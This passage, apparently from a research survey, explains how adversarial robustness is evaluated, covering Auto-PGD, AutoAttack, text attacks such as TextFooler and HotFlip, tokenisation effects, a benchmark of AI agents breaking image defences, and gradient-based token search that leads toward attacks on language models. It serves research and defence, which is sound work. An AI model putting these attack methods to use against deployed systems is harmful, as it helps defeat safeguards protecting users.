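An adaptive attack can also fail because it contains a mistake. Carlini and colleagues collected checks that expose such mistakes, and the most basic is to remove the budget. An attacker with no limit can replace a picture of a cat with a picture of a dog, so accuracy must fall to zero. The tester raises the budget in stages and plots the accuracy. If the curve levels off above zero, the attack is missing adversarial examples that exist, and its results at small budgets can't be trusted either.

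Well before that point, at an l2 distance of 9, no classifier can withstand changes to most MNIST digits, because more than half of them lie that close to a digit with a different label.

The other main checks compare a stronger attacker with a weaker one:

- A larger budget should never reduce the attack's success.
- An iterated attack should beat a one-step attack. If it does not, it is probably stuck.
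- An attack that uses gradients should beat one that does not, on almost every picture as well as on average. The l2 result that Mądry and colleagues had to correct fails this check.
- Random noise should not turn up adversarial examples that the gradient search missed. Carlini and colleagues suggest a few hundred thousand random samples on each of about a hundred pictures.
- Doubling the number of steps should make no difference. For CIFAR-10 with a budget of 8, attacks with a step size of 1 generally settle within 100 or 1,000 steps, though one defence needed a million.

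They also recommend counting a picture as a failure if any attack on it succeeds. If two attacks each fool the model on 30% of the pictures, together they may fool it on anywhere from 30% to 60%. The combined figure gives the tightest upper bound on robust accuracy that the attack results allow.

Failing a check shows that something is wrong, but Carlini and colleagues warn that there are probably completely ineffective defences that would pass every check on the list.

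### Why PGD's own settings can mislead

Croce and Hein (2020) found in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* that even researchers who tried to follow the checklist could get their evaluations wrong. They wanted a test that users didn't have to tune, and began with two of PGD's settings.

The first was the fixed step size. In the bent two-pixel example, the logit is lowest at b = 0.54. A run that starts at 0.50 with a step size of 0.03 goes to 0.53, then alternates between 0.56 and 0.53, so extra steps don't help. Halving the step size at 0.53 takes b to 0.545, which is closer. In Croce and Hein's experiments on real networks, the loss also levelled off after a few steps at most step sizes, so the number of steps is a poor measure of an attack's strength.

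The second was the cross-entropy loss. Its gradient is a sum with one term for each class. The true class's term is multiplied by (p − 1), where p is the probability the network assigns to that class, and every other class's term is multiplied by that class's probability. When the network is almost certain of the true class, all these factors are close to zero.

A network can reach that state without becoming any more robust. Multiplying all its logits by 10 changes none of its answers. But if the true class led the others by 20, it now leads by 200, and the other classes' probabilities fall from about two in a billion to about 10⁻⁸⁷. The commonly used 32-bit numbers cannot represent anything so small, so the computed gradient is exactly zero. Croce and Hein found one published CIFAR-10 network where this happened to almost every entry of the gradient. Dividing the logits by a constant made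 PGD work again.

### Auto-PGD

Croce and Hein's replacement, Auto-PGD, chooses its own step size. The user sets only the number of steps. With 100 steps and a budget of 8, it works as follows:

1. Start with a step size of 16, the full width of the ball.
2. At each step, find where ordinary PGD would go. Move 75% of the way there, add 25% of the previous move, and project back into the ball.
3. Stop to check progress after steps 22, 41, 57, 70, 80, 87, 93 and 99. Halve the step size if fewer than 75% of the steps since the last check raised the loss. Halve it also if the last check left the step size alone and the best loss has not improved since.
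4. After halving, go back to the best point found so far and continue from there.

The attack first takes large steps over a long stretch to explore the whole ball. Later checks are closer together, which allows a finer search around the best point.

For the loss, they proposed the difference of logits ratio (DLR):

DLR = −(z_y − z_r) / (z₁ − z₃)

Here z_y is the logit of the true class, z_r is the highest logit among the other classes, and z₁ and z₃ are the highest and third-highest logits overall. If the true class has a logit of 5 and the next two classes have 4 and 1, the loss is −(5 − 4)/(5 − 1) = −0.25. Multiplying every logit by 10 gives −10/40, which is still −0.25, so scaling the logits can no longer make the gradient vanish. The loss is positive only when the answer is wrong. A targeted version replaces z_r with the logit of one chosen wrong class, and the attack runs once for each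 target. Robey and colleagues later gave a theoretical argument for searching class by class.

On 43 networks trained for l-infinity robustness, the best fixed version of PGD with cross-entropy loss reduced average accuracy to 54.84%, and Auto-PGD with the same loss reduced it to 54.00%. With the DLR loss, plain PGD reduced it to 50.47% and Auto-PGD to 48.53%, so most of the improvement came from the change of loss.

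### AutoAttack

Croce and Hein combined four attacks into AutoAttack, with all settings fixed in advance:

- Auto-PGD on cross-entropy, run once.
- Auto-PGD on the targeted DLR loss, run against nine wrong classes.
- FAB, which looks for the smallest change that alters the answer instead of the highest loss inside the ball. It also runs against nine wrong classes.
- Square Attack, a random search that reads the network's scores up to 5,000 times and uses no gradients.

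AutoAttack counts a picture as a failure if any of its four attacks succeeds. Using different kinds of attack matters because three of the four fail badly on at least one network. On one CIFAR-10 network, Auto-PGD with cross-entropy left accuracy at 89.48%, while the targeted version reduced it to 0.00%. Square Attack doesn't use gradients, so it can still work when every gradient is useless. Carlini and colleagues include gradient-free attacks in their recommended checks, so AutoAttack automates part of their checklist.

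AutoAttack was tested on more than 50 models from 35 papers. Of these, 49 gave the same answer on every run, and AutoAttack found lower accuracy than the original papers reported for all but one, where the difference was 0.03 points. Accuracy dropped by more than 10 points for 13 of the 49 and by more than 30 points for eight. The largest drop on CIFAR-10 was for a network by Wang and Zhang, from 66.9% to 26.93%. Accuracy also dropped by more than 10 points in seven of nine tests of randomised defences.

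AutoAttack lowered the accuracy of Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network from 47.04% to 44.04%, below the 44.71% reached by the best entry in their public challenge. It left their MNIST network with 88.50% accuracy, slightly more than the 88.00% left by the best challenge entry. A general test with no tuning had thus come close to matching years of work by attackers who could study a single network. Square Attack lowered the MNIST network's accuracy more than either version of Auto-PGD did, so the network's gradients were probably still somewhat misleading even at the budget used in training.

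Croce and Hein present AutoAttack as a minimum test for new defences and do not claim that it replaces adaptive attacks. A defence designed after 2020 could defeat all four of its components, by accident or on purpose. RobustBench, the public leaderboard that grew out of their results, deals with this partly by generally excluding defences with zero gradients, random components or an optimisation loop that runs before each answer, which are the features that cause the three forms of masking.

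### Distance from the true worst case

In exact tests by Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake, PGD's error estimate was within 0.3 percentage points of the true error on one small network, but off by nearly ten points on another with a larger perturbation budget. No fixed correction can therefore turn a PGD score into robust accuracy.

In the one case where Croce and Hein could compare AutoAttack with a certificate, the gap between them was narrower. An MNIST network trained to be verifiable had a reported accuracy of 96.38% under attack with a budget of 0.3. AutoAttack reduced this to 93.96%, and the certified lower bound is 93.32%. AutoAttack therefore overestimates the number of robust digits by at most 64 out of 10,000, while the original figure was too high by at least 242. Still, training for verification probably also makes it easier for attacks to measure a network's robustness accurately, so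 the gap could be wider for the networks at the top of the CIFAR-10 leaderboard.

Even an exact result applies only to the pictures tested. Carlini and colleagues point out that proving no adversarial example exists near any of 10,000 test digits does not guarantee that none exists near the next digit.

### Objections to the norm ball

A better search does not help if the ball is the wrong set. Gilmer and others argued in 2018 that small-norm attacks are a poor match for real threats, and Carlini and colleagues cite them and call this threat model "highly limited". Someone hiding malware from a classifier has to keep the program working, but can change as much of it as they like. Someone trying to get a banned picture past a filter may not mind if the result looks odd. Protection inside one ball also carries over poorly to other kinds of change. Athalye and colleagues note that training only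 on l-infinity examples gives limited robustness under other distances.

Carlini and colleagues defend the ball mainly by arguing that a network must be robust inside it to be robust against less restricted attackers. They add that an exact definition makes claims testable. Two groups can attack the same network under the same rules and agree on which attack did more damage, which is how the errors of 2018 and 2020 came to light. For defences meant to be robust in general, Carlini and colleagues recommend also testing with rotations, shifts and common kinds of image corruption.

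The necessary-condition argument fails at budgets large enough to change what a picture shows. Carlini and colleagues note that noise of 0.2 on the 0-to-1 scale, or about 51 on the 0-to-255 scale, makes most CIFAR-10 pictures unrecognisable. The standard budget of 8 seemed small enough to avoid this problem until researchers examined the images that attacks on robust networks produce.

### Scaling and the human study

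Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, asked why CIFAR-10 was still unsolved after a decade of work. They trained networks with 6 million to 316 million weights on 5 million to 100 million artificial pictures of varying quality, all with adversarial training. They then fitted formulas of this kind to the results:

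L = A/N^α + B/D^β + E

N is the number of weights, D is the number of training pictures, and L is a loss that combines performance on unaltered and attacked pictures. The first two terms shrink as N and D grow, but E does not. In the full version, B and E also depend on the quality of the artificial pictures.

The formulas helped them choose more efficient settings, and their best network reached 73.71% under AutoAttack, up from the previous record of 71.07%, and 93.68% on unaltered pictures. But the formulas also predict that robust accuracy levels off near 90%, even with unlimited computation and perfect training data. Matching their estimate of human performance would take about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, or roughly 3,000 years on 25,000 of the high-end processors of the time.

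To find out where the limit comes from, the team looked at the 2,629 test pictures on which AutoAttack had fooled their best network. Three team members and GPT-4 labelled the altered versions, and the three people then labelled the originals. Their average accuracy was 25 percentage points lower on the altered pictures. The team counted a picture as valid if at least two of the four labellers got it right, or if one person did so with high confidence, which left 727 invalid pictures. Of these, 39% were deceptive, meaning that most of the people gave the same wrong answer as the network. The rest no longer showed anything clear.

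If people correctly classified all 7,371 pictures that the network got right, their average accuracy on the whole attacked test set would be 90.46%, close to the limit the formulas predict. The agreement is suggestive, but both numbers are rough, because the labellers were three of the researchers and the formulas extrapolate far beyond any network trained so far.

The invalid pictures matter more for the test. They make up about 7% of the test set, and a classifier that saw exactly as people do would be marked wrong on them. Failing on these pictures is not evidence that a model would fail against a realistic attacker, so the necessary-condition argument does not cover them. Excluding them raises the network's score from 73.71% to 79.49% and the estimated human score to 96.46%. The problem also grows as defences improve, because attacks on robust networks are more likely to produce changes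 that fool people too.

Progress since then has been slow. Bunzel's *VanillaBench* lists 75.28% for the top CIFAR-10 network in 2026, less than two points above the 2024 result. On ImageNet, the l-infinity network that Croce and Hein tested in 2020 had 63.4% accuracy on unaltered photographs but only 27.6% under attack with a budget of 4, half the CIFAR-10 budget.

### AI agents as attackers

Adaptive attacks still need skilled people, and Carlini and colleagues estimated in 2019 that only one paper re-evaluates existing defences for every ten that propose new ones. AI agents could change this. *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tests whether language models can carry out these attacks on their own. It contains 51 implementations of published image defences in their original, often messy research code, and 24 tidy versions written as exercises for students. The agent gets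 the code, a budget and 1,000 pictures, and must return altered pictures within the budget. It succeeds if the defence's accuracy falls below half of its normal level.

The agent works in four stages. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model on real defences in the first version of the study, the numbers fell at each one:

| Stage | Defences completed, out of 51 |
|---|---|
| Run the defended classifier on a picture | 31 |
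| Obtain gradients | 22 |
| Make a one-step attack work | 13 |
| Make PGD work | 11 |

Many failures were ordinary software problems. No model broke any of the 16 defences written for an outdated version of the TensorFlow software library, because the models kept calling functions that version does not have. The later failures came from gradient masking. When the gradient existed but pointed in a useless direction, no model found the remedy. In one case, a model replaced a step that had no gradient with an invented step that added up the pixel values.

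Those 11 successes are the 21% that the study first reported for real defences. The highest score on the exercises, 75%, came from an older model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which broke only 13% of the real defences. In the July 2025 conference version, Carlini, Debenedetti and colleagues (2025) reported that Claude Opus 4 broke 30% of the real defences and 79% of the exercises, and that a combination of agents broke 37% and 87%. Opus 4 scored only four points higher than 3.5 Sonnet on the exercises but broke more than twice as many real defences, so scores on tidy code predict poorly how well a model can break real defences. These models all date from mid-2025 or earlier, and current agents would probably do better.

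## From 2017: attempts to define a small change to a text

The repairs to the image test improved the search but kept the same norm ball. Researchers who began attacking text classifiers around 2017 had no equivalent of that ball. Some misspelled words, some replaced, inserted or removed them, and some rewrote whole sentences. They also had different rules for how far the result could be from the original. In *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language*, Morris, Lifland and colleagues (2020) explain that a small change is hard to define for text because a person can see any difference between two texts, whereas two different images can look identical.

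### Five measures of closeness

Most of the definitions have the same form. An altered text counts as an adversarial example if the classifier's answer changes and the alteration stays within a limit. They differ in what the limit applies to:

- The number of tokens replaced. The tester compares the two texts position by position and counts the differences. Wider versions also count insertions and deletions. If each word is one token, "a winter's day" is one replacement away from "a summer's day".
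- Character edit distance, or Levenshtein distance. This is the smallest number of single-character insertions, deletions and replacements that turns one text into the other. It is 1 from "film" to "films" and 5 from "film" to "movie".
- Synonym lists. Each word has a list of permitted substitutes, and the attacker may pick one from each list. The lists often come from WordNet, a database that groups English words by sense.
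- Sentence similarity. A separate neural network turns each text into a vector, and the cosine of the angle between the two vectors must stay above a threshold.
- Distance between embeddings. The vector of each new word must lie close to the vector of the word it replaces. For vectors u and v of length 1 at an angle θ, ‖u − v‖² = 2 − 2cos θ, so a minimum cosine of 0.5 is the same as a maximum Euclidean distance of 1, and a minimum of 0.9 is the same as a maximum of about 0.45.

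All five definitions allow changes that alter a text's meaning. Deleting "not" from "I would not watch it again" reverses a review with one token edit, and changing "now" to "not" takes one character. WordNet lists "recommend" with "commend" under one sense and with "urge" and "advocate" under another. Chiang and Lee (2022), in *Are Synonym Substitution Attacks Really Synonym Substitution Attacks?*, point out that only "commend" fits the film review "I highly recommend it". In one review that Morris and colleagues reprint, an attack with limits on both sentence similarity and embedding distance changed "hardly memorable" to "just memorable".

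These definitions also exclude texts that mean the same thing. A faithful paraphrase can change every token, as when "The film bored me" becomes "I found that movie dull". Neither a list of single-word substitutes nor a limit on the distance between swapped words allows this change. A sentence-similarity threshold could in principle allow it, but a threshold high enough to exclude most changes of meaning also excludes harmless changes. Hauser, Meng and colleagues (2021), in *BERT is Robust! A Case Against Synonym-Based Adversarial Examples in Text Classification*, note that the thresholds Morris and colleagues proposed would reject substitutions that their own human judges had accepted.

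Even a perfect measure of meaning would not be enough, because a robustness test requires the right answer to stay the same, and that depends on the task. Replacing "kid" with "girl" is harmless when the task is to tell good reviews from bad ones, but it matters when the task is to decide whether "a kid is running" follows from another sentence about a kid whose sex isn't specified. Replacing "why" with "wherefore" keeps the meaning but could change the right answer for a classifier that separates Early Modern from Modern English.

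### Counting a budget

If a text has 10 tokens and the vocabulary has 50,000, an attacker who may replace one token chooses among 10 positions and 49,999 other tokens, which gives about 500,000 texts. Replacing exactly two tokens allows 45 pairs of positions and 49,999² pairs of tokens, or about 112 billion texts. At 1,000 texts a second, testing the first set would take a little over eight minutes and the second about three and a half years.

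Both sets are tiny compared with the 17^3072 images in the ball around a CIFAR-10 picture, so their size does not explain why text is harder to search. PGD can search the pixel ball because it has a direction to follow and an exact way to return to the ball, and token replacement provides neither.

If raising a colour value from 120 to 121 increases the loss, raising it to 125 probably increases it further. Token numbers are only labels, so token 4,001 need not resemble token 4,000. The loss still has a gradient with respect to a token's embedding, and from 2017 attackers used it to guess which replacement would increase the loss most, but each replacement moves the embedding to a distant point.

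Clipping has no good counterpart in text either. If an attack is limited to two replacements and the search has made five, undoing any three brings the text back within the limit. There are ten ways to choose those three, and the resulting texts are all equally close to the one the search had reached. The tester has to run the classifier on all ten to learn which does the most damage. With a sentence-similarity limit, there is no formula for the nearest allowed text, so attacks generate candidates and discard those whose similarity score is too low.

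### TextFooler

Jin, Jin and colleagues (2019), in *Is BERT Really Robust?*, built an attack of this generate-and-discard kind, TextFooler, which later studies often took as their test case. It needs only the probabilities that a classifier returns, with no access to weights or gradients. For a classifier of film reviews it works as follows:

1. Delete each word in turn and record how much the classifier's output changes. Suppose a review is 95% likely to be positive according to the classifier. Without "gripping" the figure is 60%, so "gripping" scores 0.35. Without "funny" it is 45%, and the answer changes. In that case the score adds the fall for "positive" to the rise for "negative", which makes 1.00.
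2. Rank the words by score and drop common function words such as "the".
3. For the top word, here "funny", collect up to 50 words with nearby embeddings. The embeddings come from a set that other researchers had adjusted to pull synonyms together and push antonyms apart.
4. Keep the candidates that are the same part of speech and leave the sentence-similarity score above a threshold.
5. If any remaining candidate changes the classifier's answer, use the one with the highest similarity score and stop. Otherwise use the one that most reduces the probability of the true class, and go on to the next word.

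Jin and colleagues tested TextFooler on BERT, a Google language model that researchers commonly adapted for classification. On one-sentence film reviews, it reduced BERT's accuracy from 86.0% to 11.5%. It changed 16.7% of the words, or about three in an average 20-word review, and ran the classifier 166 times per review. When the attack picked words at random instead of by score, accuracy fell only to 68.3%. The search is efficient, but it is a poor test of robustness if the changed reviews deserve a different label.

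### Human judgements of the altered texts

Jin and colleagues ran their own check on 100 altered film reviews, made to fool a different network, and 100 altered sentence pairs, with two judges for each task. The judges' labels for the altered reviews matched those for the originals 92% of the time. The altered reviews averaged 0.91 for similarity to the originals, on a scale from 0 (dissimilar) to 1 (similar).

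Morris and colleagues objected to asking whether two passages are similar, since people tend to say yes if only a few words differ. They instead asked crowd workers whether the changes "preserve the original meaning", from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). Ten workers judged each text, with 100 texts for each combination of attack and dataset. TextFooler averaged 3.28 and an older attack based on a genetic algorithm averaged 2.70, both below the minimum of 4 that Morris and colleagues wanted. The judgements were noisy, with only about five of the ten workers on average choosing the most common answer.

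Hauser and colleagues looked only at single-word substitutions, 100 from each of four attacks. Crowd workers saw each changed word in a short fragment of text and rated from 1 to 7 how strongly they agreed that the meaning was preserved. Only 24% of TextFooler's substitutions scored above 5, which meant "somewhat agree". The attack with the strictest sentence-similarity limit had the lowest average score, 1.85, because it chose from words that fit the context, and such words can still change the meaning of a sentence.

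Most attacks change several words. If 24% of substitutions are acceptable and an attack makes three, the chance that all three are acceptable is 0.24³, or about 1.4%. Hauser and colleagues averaged this chance over the number of words each attack changed and estimated that about 4% of TextFooler's successes kept the meaning, and about 1% for the weakest attack. The calculation treats substitutions as independent, which they argue makes the estimates too high, because readers are less forgiving of a sentence with several odd words.

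The 92% and the 4% are less contradictory than they look, because the first measures whether a review is still positive or negative and the second measures whether every changed word kept its meaning. A clumsy substitution can leave a review just as favourable, so TextFooler probably changes the correct label much less often than it changes the meaning, and the label is what matters for a sentiment classifier. But it does sometimes change the label too, as when it replaced "riveting" with "baffling" in a favourable review.

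To find where bad substitutes come from, Chiang and Lee examined the 26,600 substitutions that a WordNet-based attack made in 4,140 news items. Only 20.2% matched the sense of the original word, and 75.4% belonged to a different sense, like "urge" for "recommend". They then took the 30 nearest neighbours of each word in TextFooler's embeddings. On average, 0.22 of the 30 were synonyms in the right sense, 1.01 were synonyms in a wrong sense, and 27.22 had no listed relation to the word. WordNet omits many acceptable substitutes, and a program decided which sense each word had, but the resulting errors cannot explain so wide a gap.

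People also notice the changes. Morris and colleagues mixed original and altered film reviews and asked workers which ones a computer had altered. The workers flagged 57% of the altered reviews and 19% of the originals. In *How do humans perceive adversarial text?*, a larger study, Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and Cordy (2023) showed 378 participants more than 3,000 texts from three datasets and nine attacks. The participants spotted 60.3% of the altered texts. Whether this matters depends on the threat model. For example, readers of a pirated document may know that someone has altered it to get past a filter and not care.

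### Success rates and thresholds

Morris and colleagues then changed TextFooler's limits to match their judges. They raised the minimum cosine between swapped words to 0.9 and the minimum between whole sentences to 0.98, and added a grammar checker. The results for BERT were:

| Reviews | Meaning rating, before and after | Attack success rate, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Film reviews, long (IMDB) | 3.41 → 4.06 | 85.0% → 13.9% |
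| Business reviews (Yelp) | 3.05 → 3.94 | 93.2% → 5.3% |
| Film reviews, one sentence (MR) | 3.37 → 4.18 | 86.6% → 10.6% |

Most of the drop came from the limit on swapped words. Removing only that limit raised the success rate back to between 53% and 87%, depending on the dataset. The similarity threshold therefore has the same role as ε, and a success rate is as hard to interpret without it as an image result is without a perturbation budget. The value TextFooler used is uncertain, because Jin and colleagues give the minimum cosine similarity between words as 0.7, while both later studies give it as 0.5.

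Different thresholds had already misled researchers about which attack was better. TextFooler had a higher published success rate than the genetic algorithm, but the genetic algorithm had worked under a stricter limit. When Morris and colleagues gave both searches the same limits, the genetic algorithm succeeded more often, with 95.0% against 91.1% under TextFooler's limits and 12.0% against 10.6% under the strict ones. It also needed more than 40 times as many runs of the classifier. The small margin suggests that attacks failed under strict limits mostly because few adversarial examples existed, rather than because the searches were too short, though neither search is exhaustive or considers full paraphrases.

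Hauser and colleagues reached a similar view of BERT by defending it against attack. Training it on texts with randomly substituted words reduced TextFooler's success rate on news items from 85.0% to 52.4%. When they also had the model classify eight randomly altered copies of each text and combined the results, the rate fell to 3.9%. They applied this step only after the attack had chosen its words, so an attack designed to account for it might well do better.

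### What tokenisation adds

People edit characters and words, but a language model receives tokens, and a small edit to the characters can change the whole token sequence. *Stochasticity in Tokenisation Improves Robustness* (Steger, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a small vocabulary that contains every single letter, the pieces "re", "ol" and "ution", and the whole word "revolution". The usual rule turns "revolution" into one token. If a typing error changes the "i" to an "o", a character distance of 1, neither "revolution" nor "ution" matches any more, and the word needs at least eight tokens: "re", "v", "ol" and five more single letters.

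The same vocabulary also allows nine ways to split the correctly spelled word, from a single token to ten separate letters. The number of possible splits grows exponentially with the length of a text. Two inputs can therefore be the same text but share no tokens.

Steger and colleagues measured how much this matters by splitting test questions at random. Llama-1b, a small open language model that they had fine-tuned on questions about the letters in words, lost 29.8% of its accuracy. Fine-tuning on randomly split text instead kept accuracy almost constant and did not reduce it on normally split text. The effect was smaller on ordinary questions. The accuracy of a larger Llama model, given ten solved examples before each question, fell from 83.8% to 72.3% on the letter questions, but only from 81.4% to 80.2% on questions about everyday physical situations.

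Searching for the worst way to split a text into tokens does more damage than splitting it at random. An attacker who can only type text can't choose the split, because the tokeniser always applies its usual rule. The threat model therefore has to specify whether the attacker submits characters or tokens.

Insertions cause a separate problem. Adding a word at the start of a text shifts every later token by one position, so the two texts may differ at every position even though the edit distance is 1. Texts of different lengths also cannot be subtracted to give the change δ, as images can, and the gradient at the original text has no entry for a token that has not been inserted yet.

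### Image models that read tokens

Some image models convert a picture to tokens, so researchers can apply both a pixel budget and a token count to the same input. Loughzali, Reki and colleagues (2026) did this with medical scans in *Adversarial Attacks Expose Path-Dependent Failures in Discrete Medical Image Tokenizers*. Most of the tokenisers they tested use a network to turn the picture into vectors, then give each vector the token whose entry in a fixed table is nearest. A vector that moves far enough to be nearer another entry gets a different token.

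They used PGD to push the vectors across the nearest boundary and as far beyond it as the pixel budget allowed. A control attack also aimed to push vectors across the boundary, but its objective did not favor moving a vector further once its token had changed. They tested the altered pictures on LLaVA-Med, a model that answers questions about scans, using 99 pairs of pictures and questions that it had answered correctly before the pictures were altered. The questions were about the type of scan or the part of the body shown.

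| Budget | Main attack: tokens changed | Main attack: answers still right | Control: tokens changed | Control: answers still right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2/255 | 98.7% | 59% | 99.5% | 96% |
| 4/255 | 99.8% | 13% | 99.9% | 97% |
| 8/255 | 100.0% | 1% | 100.0% | 98% |

The budgets apply to pixel values scaled from −1 to 1, so the smallest is about one unit on the 0-to-255 scale. At that budget, nearly every token changed, but most answers stayed intact. Larger budgets could change few additional tokens, but the main attack then ruined the answers, while the control left them intact.

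The distance that the vectors moved explains the results much better. The main attack moved them about twice as far as the control at every budget. But that distance isn't a common unit either, because its scale depends on the tokeniser. In a related test at 2/255, the average distance was 1.8 for one tokeniser and 75 for another. The damage also depended on how the tokens were used afterwards. With LLaVA-Med's tokeniser, the score of a classifier that worked directly on the tokenised scans fell from 0.919 to 0.239, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing. When the model first turned the tokens back into a picture, the score of a classifier applied to that picture fell only from 0.954 to 0.923.

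The question-answering test covers only one model and 20 pictures from each of three collections. Its result also can't carry over directly to text, because a different text token usually means different words, whereas two neighbouring entries in an image tokeniser may well stand for almost the same patch of picture. But the test does show that a count of changed tokens can reach its maximum while the model's behaviour barely changes.

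### Certificates and the LEAF text encoder

The best argument for bounded text tests is that when the set of allowed texts is finite, it is sometimes possible to prove that none of them changes the classifier's answer. Suppose a classifier gives each word a score and calls a review positive if the scores add up to more than zero. In "a fascinating, riveting story", "fascinating" might score 1.2, "riveting" 0.9 and "story" 0.1. If the lowest-scoring substitutes allowed for these words score 0.5, 0.3 and −0.2, the lowest possible total is 0.6, so no combination of substitutes can change the answer. With ten options for each word, finding the lowest score for each of the three words is enough to cover all 1,000 texts.

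Interval arithmetic can extend the idea to neural networks, which do more than add up scores. It starts from the range of values spanned by the embeddings of the permitted words at each position. Two groups published certificates of this kind for text in 2019, and one group's certificates covered a limited number of character edits. The ranges also include points that don't correspond to any word, so the proofs can be much too cautious. In 2021, Hauser and colleagues wrote that these methods did not yet scale to large models and datasets.

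Mistakes in the synonym lists also carry over into the proof. If the list for "recommend" includes "urge", the classifier must treat the two words alike to be certified, whether or not it should. Proving that a classifier's answers stay the same also doesn't show that they are right. One of the image tokenisers that Loughzali and colleagues tested had certificates for at least 98% of its answers on two sets of scans, but its accuracy was exactly 50%, no better than guessing between two answers.

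If only one character edit is allowed, the tester can try every possible edit. A text of 200 characters, with 95 possible characters, has just under 38,000 neighbours at edit distance 1. Running the classifier on all of them gives an exact answer without computing bounds, and this is practical for a small model. With two edits, replacements alone give about 176 million texts.

Researchers have also trained models to withstand such edits. In *Robustness in Both Domains*, Abad Rocamora, Schlarmann and colleagues (2025) worked on CLIP, a model that turns pictures and captions into vectors in a shared space. They chose character edits because word substitutions often change the meaning, and they cite an attack whose designers found that 56.5% of the texts it produced had changed in meaning. Their method, LEAF, adapts the min-max objective of adversarial training to adjust CLIP's text encoder,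 the part that converts text into vectors. It trains the encoder so that the vector for a caption with its worst character edit stays close to the original encoder's vector for the unaltered caption.

LEAF replaces PGD with a two-round search for a damaging edit. It first tries a space at each of 50 random positions and keeps the position with the highest loss. It then tries 50 random characters at that position and keeps the one with the highest loss. This takes 100 trials per caption, whatever the caption's length. Attacking 128 captions took 3.2 seconds, compared with 15 to 118 seconds for two versions of an earlier attack called Charmer.

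The test task was to sort news items from the AG-News dataset into four topics, using a version of CLIP whose image encoder was already robust. With its ordinary text encoder, accuracy under a one-character Charmer attack was 44.5%. With LEAF it was 63.3%, and accuracy on unaltered news fell only from 78.7% to 78.0%. Changing one character still lowered accuracy with LEAF by about 15 points. Charmer tries only some of the possible edits, so 63.3% is an upper bound on accuracy under the worst one-character edit.

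Even a one-character edit can be too large for CLIP's other uses. In text-to-image generation, it can turn one word into another, so the model correctly draws a different object. Abad Rocamora and colleagues therefore excluded from training any edit that created a new English word. Accuracy on unaltered ImageNet photographs fell from 74.7% to 65.5% when they trained without this rule, and much less when they trained with it.

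Character budgets make most sense where readers can understand misspelled words and the right answer depends on the text as a whole, as in sorting news by topic, finding pictures from a mistyped description, and filtering abuse or spam. Word-substitution budgets suit tasks such as sentiment classification, provided that people have checked the listed substitutes in context. Neither kind suits tasks in which one word or digit can determine the answer, as in contracts, dosages, arithmetic or computer code. All of these budgets measure change from an original text, and the right answer for that text must be known.

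## From 2017: using gradients to search over tokens

TextFooler and LEAF look for damaging edits by trying them, and each trial requires running the model. An attacker who can read the model's weights can estimate the effect of every possible replacement from a single gradient computation. These estimates turned out to be rough, and for several years researchers could not tell whether an attack failed because the model was robust or because the search was poor.

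### HotFlip's estimate

Ebrahimi, Rao and colleagues (2017), in *HotFlip*, attacked a news classifier that reads text one character at a time. Their method swaps characters, but the same arithmetic works for tokens. Suppose a position in the text holds token a, and g is the gradient of the loss with respect to the embedding at that position. If eₐ and e_b are the embeddings of tokens a and b, the estimated change in the loss from replacing a with b is

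ΔL ≈ (e_b − eₐ) · g

The dot product multiplies the two vectors entry by entry and adds the results. The fast gradient sign method relies on the same linear approximation, but here the vocabulary fixes the direction and length of every available move.

One forward and one backward pass through the model give g at every position. Multiplying g by the embedding table then scores every token in the vocabulary at each position. For a text of 10 tokens and a vocabulary of 50,000, one gradient computation produces about 500,000 estimates, whereas measuring the effects exactly would take about 500,000 runs of the model.

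HotFlip uses a beam search to make several swaps. It keeps the ten most promising altered texts, recomputes the gradient for each after every swap, and adds up the estimated gains. When allowed to change up to 10% of the characters, it made the news classifier give a wrong answer with at least 90% confidence on more than 90% of the texts. The changes rarely misled people, whose median accuracy fell only from 87.5% to 85.7%.

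Word swaps worked far less well. Ebrahimi and his colleagues required the two words to have a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 and the same part of speech, and they did not swap common function words. With one or two swaps, they found adversarial examples for only 41 film reviews, 2% of those the classifier had labelled correctly. It is unclear from this result alone whether few such examples existed or the search missed them.

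Adversarial training on real character swaps reduced HotFlip's success rate from 98.2% to 69.3%, but adversarial training on small continuous changes to the character embeddings reduced it only to 87.4%.

### Why the estimate fails over a jump

PGD on images uses the same kind of linear estimate, but it changes each colour value by only a unit or two before computing a new gradient. A token swap can't be split into small steps, so the attack has to use the gradient at the original token to estimate the effect of moving the whole distance to another embedding. The estimate ignores curvature, and the resulting error grows with the distance.

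Suppose a model's embeddings have two entries, moving the embedding by (u, w) changes the loss by 2u + w − u², and the attacker wants to raise the loss. The gradient at the starting point is (2, 1), so the estimated change is 2u + w, which omits the −u² term.

| Replacement | Difference in embedding | Estimated change in loss | True change in loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | (3, 0) | +6 | −3 |
| B | (0.5, 0.5) | +1.5 | +1.25 |
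| C | (0, 1) | +1 | +1 |

An attack that relies on the estimates picks A, which lowers the loss. Running the model on all three candidates would lead it to pick B instead. If the attacker could change u gradually, as with a pixel, small steps would lead to u = 1, where the loss is highest along that direction, but no token has its embedding there.

The error is large on real models. *Faster-GCG* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2024) took the most promising tokens according to the gradient and compared their predicted ranking with their ranking by true change in loss. Over 640 samples, the agreement was 0.044, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none. Adding a penalty for distance between embeddings raised it to 0.285, which supports the view that long jumps cause part of the error.

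That comparison covers only tokens already on the shortlist, so the gradient could still be useful for choosing it. Cardoso, Oliveira and Martins (2026), in *ADAPT*, found evidence that it is while searching for prompts that strongly activate a chosen feature inside Gemma 2 2B, a small Google language model. When they drew replacements at random from the whole vocabulary, tokens with high gradient rankings were more often improvements. Within the top 1,024, improvements were spread almost evenly over the ranks, although the largest ones clustered near the top.

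The gradient can therefore narrow a vocabulary to a shortlist, but it is a poor guide to which token on the shortlist is best. Later attacks make up for this by running the model on many candidates.

### AutoPrompt, ARCA and PEZ

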